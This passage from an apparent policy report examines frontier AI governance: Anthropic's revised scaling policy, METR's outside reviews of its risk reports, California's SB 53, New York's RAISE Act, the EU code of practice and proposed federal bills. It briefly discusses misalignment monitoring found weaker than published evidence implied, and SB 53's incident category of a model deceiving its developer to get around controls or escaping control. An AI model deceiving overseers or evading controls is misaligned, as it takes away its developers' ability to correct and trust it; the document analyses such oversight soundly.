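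In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the dropped commitment among nine criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, and listed decisions that had cost it money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were real sacrifices but suspects that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. A record of sacrifices is evidence of good intentions, but competitors and regulators can't tell from it what the company will do next time.

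Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with recent versions, so outsiders can at least see what it changed.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with a promise of more openness. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months. In the reports, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it has decided to go ahead with them. The policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances, but Anthropic has let the evaluation group METR review parts of both reports published so far.

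The first review, by METR (2026), concerned the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low, partly based on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

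The second review covered misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and ran no tests of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

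Models are becoming more capable, so if their limited capability is the main reason risk is low, risk will rise with each new model unless safeguards also improve.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write more cautiously.

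For its next review, METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought that Anthropic's models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, but a commitment is weaker if the company can change the threshold as its models approach it.

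Greater access came with more secrecy. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement.

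The reports have also revealed failures that outsiders would probably have missed. A blog post on computer security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic cites this safeguard as its framework's main success. A company can therefore break a commitment without intending to, and a reviewer who checks only its written policy will not find out.

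### A delay that no commitment required

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic might extend it if progress was too slow by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

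The delay is evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes slow down even when no rule requires it and no rival has agreed to do the same. Delaying may also cost less than the two-company example assumes. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about safety. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters when it went public, less than two weeks before the delay, and a coalition of critics had declared shortly before the delay that it was not a safe AI company. Public pressure may therefore have acted as the kind of penalty that makes it worthwhile to keep a safeguard.

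Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model helps develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how cautious its chief executive thinks one company can be while its competitors have promised nothing similar.

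## Laws that bind companies to codes and to their own safety plans

Since January 2026, a large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty in California. The company writes the framework but no longer makes the final decision on whether it has complied. New York has passed a similar law, and in the EU, developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. All three leave much of the content to the companies, so their effect depends largely on who can reject a weak plan and what happens to a company that doesn't follow its plan.

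### Enforced self-regulation

John Braithwaite, one of the researchers behind the nursing-home comparison, proposed this kind of law in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, developed it as a middle way between detailed government rules, which fit many companies badly, and voluntary self-regulation, which tends to fail when safety costs money. It would work like this:

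1. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. Unions and public interest groups can comment.
3. The company sets up an internal group to enforce the rules.
4. If managers overrule that group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by staying silent.
5. Government inspectors audit the group, and courts can punish a breach of the company's rules like a breach of law.

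In co-regulation, a whole industry usually negotiates one set of norms, but here each company negotiates its own. The vendor of the ranking tool might promise to test every version on CVs from 400 disabled applicants and to withhold any version that wrongly marks down more than 5% of them. Once an authority had approved that promise, an inspector could check compliance without deciding what fairness means.

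Parts of the scheme already existed in the United States. Coal companies wrote plans for supporting the roofs of their mines, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for 60 days for failing to follow such a plan. Chrysler departed from specifications it had submitted to get its cars certified. It argued that the cars' emissions were still within federal limits, but a court upheld the penalties. A company could therefore break the law by breaking its own plan, even if it met the general standard behind the plan.

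Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a company's lawyers would spend more time on the wording of its rules than any official would, and they admit to having no fully satisfactory answer to this. They suggest minimum standards that every plan must meet, and heavier penalties for having no rules than for breaking them. They also suggest a strict default rule that applies until the company persuades the agency to accept something else.

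### When a law should require planning

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) analyse a broader group of laws, which require companies to plan how they will manage a risk but do not prescribe a technology or a result. They think such laws make most sense when the government cannot easily measure results and the companies are too varied, or change too fast, for one technical solution. Frontier AI fits this description well, since nobody can measure how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. Hiring tools fit it less well, because an authority can count who gets an interview.

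In their model, a company first decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. Let M be the company's net gain from carrying it out, and P the expected penalty for not doing so. A company that cares only about profit carries out the plan if

M > −P

If a safeguard would cost the company $10 million more than it brings in, M is −$10 million. The company will then adopt it only if the expected penalty for leaving it out is more than $10 million.

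If M is positive, a duty to plan can be enough. Massachusetts requires companies to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not require them to act on what they find. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

Enforcing only the second stage can backfire. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding a saving worth $1 million. Its expected value is $100,000, so a company will pay for it if it costs less. If the study also has a 10% chance of uncovering a problem that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix, its expected value falls to −$100,000 and the company is better off not doing the study. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause. A law that punishes companies for breaking their safety plans therefore also has to make them test for the dangers.

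Food safety provides some evidence about laws that bind companies to their own safety plans. In the late 1990s, American meat and fish processors had to start identifying the points where food could become contaminated, setting limits for each point and recording what they did. Officials did not approve the plans in advance. When the Department of Agriculture closely examined 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a company was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Staff in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans.

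Food still seems to have become safer. Salmonella prevalence fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons do not control for other causes. Even so, the figures make it plausible that mediocre plans are better than none.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". The law's heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including revenue from affiliated companies.

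AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the law. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for these approaches, and no official approves the framework.

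The developer breaks the law if it fails to publish the required documents, does not report a serious incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause names only the large ones.

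SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A frontier model that ranks every disabled applicant last does none of these things, so the law does not protect the retailer's applicants.

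The duty to report incidents mostly applies only when there is actual harm. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, for example, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. They also exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading ones, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex's summary, but the final law does not.

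The whistleblower provisions may be the most useful part. A developer cannot punish employees who work on safety risks if they tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These provisions resemble the compliance director that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, except that California protects employees who report problems without requiring them to do so. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside these companies, so the Attorney General may depend on such reports to learn that a company has broken its plan.

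### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment copied much of the wording of California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

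Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and to report an incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Both states require summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, but California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

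New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to run the law, and large developers will pay for it. They must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they don't, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication. That power could matter more than the word "detail", because the office can ask for specific information once it has seen how companies avoid giving it. Unlike SB 53, the Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

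### What the EU code gives its signatories

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission published a code of practice three weeks earlier, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

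Signatories to the safety chapter write their own frameworks and decide what level of risk they accept, as in California. But the code requires them to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, and normally have outside evaluators test the model. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

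By August 2025, the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to comply with the Act.

Signing the code brings a smaller legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard creates a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament's researchers point out. A signatory therefore has an accepted way to show compliance, but the Commission can find its evidence insufficient without first rebutting a presumption.

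Signing the code also has practical benefits. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, so the Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act, but a broken commitment could be used as evidence against the company.

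| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by the main safety duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk; signing the code is optional |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; report on new models | The same, with more detail; file an ownership statement | Assess and reduce systemic risk; signatories send frameworks and model reports to the AI Office |
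| Prior approval of the plan | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

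### An alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have safeguards against its own misbehavior, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

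No court appears to have ruled on the allegation, and either side could be right. But the dispute exposes a weakness in such laws, because the company wrote the ambiguous sentence and was the first to interpret it. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, an agency would have read the framework beforehand and could have asked what the sentence meant. In California, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the company had misread its own document. A company that expects such cases also has a reason to make its framework vaguer.

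### Weak plans and how to strengthen them

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law allowed this because it requires a company to keep its current promises, but not to keep them unchanged. Requiring an explanation is still better than allowing unexplained changes, because rivals, journalists and legislators can examine the reasons.

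One remedy is to require minimum content in company plans. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill from May 2026, would require the state's new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review those standards every year. The legislature would set a principle and the office would turn it into rules. Coglianese and Lazer warn that an inspector friendly to a company can bend vague criteria, while very precise criteria remove the flexibility that made company plans attractive.

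A second bill published by the New York State Senate would make large developers hire a third party each year to report on whether they had followed their frameworks, where the frameworks needed more clarity or detail, and whether they had redacted more than the law allows. Such a report would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's wording. But the developer would choose and presumably pay the reviewer, and reviewers who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. New York City's bias audits had much the same problem. It might help if the state's office chose the reviewer and charged the developer for the review.

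The third remedy, approval by a regulator, comes closest to the original idea. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which had fewer resources, checked them at inspections about once a year. Approval is more practical when there are few companies, and there are only a handful of large frontier developers. American mining officials approved most routine plans within a couple of working days, though an innovative one could take up to 30. A plan for a frontier model would surely take longer, but even a year's work by several experts would cost little compared with training the model.

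Regulators are more likely to lack expertise than money. An official who does not understand a safety plan may approve it anyway, and the company could then cite the approval in its defence. A more modest rule would require approval only for changes that weaken a plan. The official would then have to compare two versions and judge the company's reasons for the change, which is easier than deciding from scratch how safe a model should be. But companies would hesitate to make ambitious promises that they might not be allowed to withdraw.

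### Penalties compared with the gains

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is about 26 minutes of revenue.

Suppose this larger company could gain $100 million by skipping a test that its framework requires and releasing a model a month early. If California were certain to catch it and imposed the maximum penalty for one violation, the company would still be $99 million better off. With New York's maximum for a repeat violation, it would be $97 million better off, and even the $30 million penalty in the original RAISE Act would have left it with a $70 million gain. In the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which would deter the company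 if it thought it had more than about a 17% chance of paying it.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the American laws. Neither defines how to count violations, and a court might treat every skipped test or misleading statement as a separate one, though it would take 100 of them to cancel out the gain in California. The Commission can also impose much less than the maximum penalty. A public finding that a company lied about its safety measures could drive away customers and employees, or help people suing it under other laws. Companies that market themselves as trustworthy have the most to lose, while a company with no such reputation could treat a $1 million penalty as little more than a fee for breaking the law.

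### Proposals in Congress and from companies

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would leave to the companies:

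- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

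The MONITOR Act would go further than Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, because officials would approve each model as well as the company's rules. This would close the gap that inspectors found in meat plants, where a company could follow a bad plan perfectly. It would also require the government to judge the safety of models that their own developers struggle to test. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could build the expertise to do this by watching the work every day. But most of that Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

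Amodei's plan for legislation, published in November, overlaps with these bills. It includes the waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one, as well as mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan asks for considerably more than SB 53, which doesn't let officials stop a company from doing something dangerous if the company's own framework allows it.

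On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would be rules based on a measurement such as pretraining loss, but "adequate safeguards" is a principle, so someone would have to decide when a company had satisfied it. If the companies decided that among themselves, the agreement would be vulnerable to the same incentives as the two vendors' promise to keep their bias test. A statute could give the decision to a regulator, but loss would still have the same weaknesses as a measure of capability.

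### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of AI companies also use it to describe a company that asks for regulation because the rules will hurt its smaller rivals more than they hurt the company itself.

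The second charge has some basis, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a law costs every developer $10 million a year in staff and paperwork, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 2% for one earning $500 million. A company that already has a safety framework, outside testers and a large legal department would spend even less to comply. Anthropic has all of these, so it could benefit from such a law whatever its motives.

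The usual reply is that the heaviest duties apply only to the largest companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework, and they impose no duties on a start-up that has never trained a model above the compute threshold. Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic's own training. A company's support for a law is a reason to read the law carefully, but it is only weak evidence that the law is bad, because a company that sincerely feared its competitors' recklessness would ask for much the same law.

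There is more evidence of pressure in the other direction, toward weaker laws. During the legislative process, the maximum penalties in both state laws were cut by at least 90%, and California's annual audit requirement was removed. Legislators may have had other reasons to compromise, such as the earlier veto, but the changes suit large developers at least as well as small ones.

Ayres and Braithwaite would counter regulatory capture by giving public interest groups a formal role alongside the company and the regulator. They do not expect these groups to match an industry's technical experts, and hope only that they can become "credible watchdogs" who raise the alarm when officials get too close to a company. Watchdogs need information to do this, but both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from their public records laws, and will publish only anonymised totals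 once a year. Security justifies some of this secrecy, but it means watchdogs must rely mostly on what companies choose to write.

### Attempts to override state laws

California's governor presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Trump administration wants one federal law to replace the state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

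SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York can both accept a report made under federal rules in place of their own incident report, if the federal rules are at least about as strict. The draft bill that Anthropic gave Congress would override stronger state laws, but none of the three proposals in Congress would. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, last checked on 10 November 2026, lists the RAISE Act as due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
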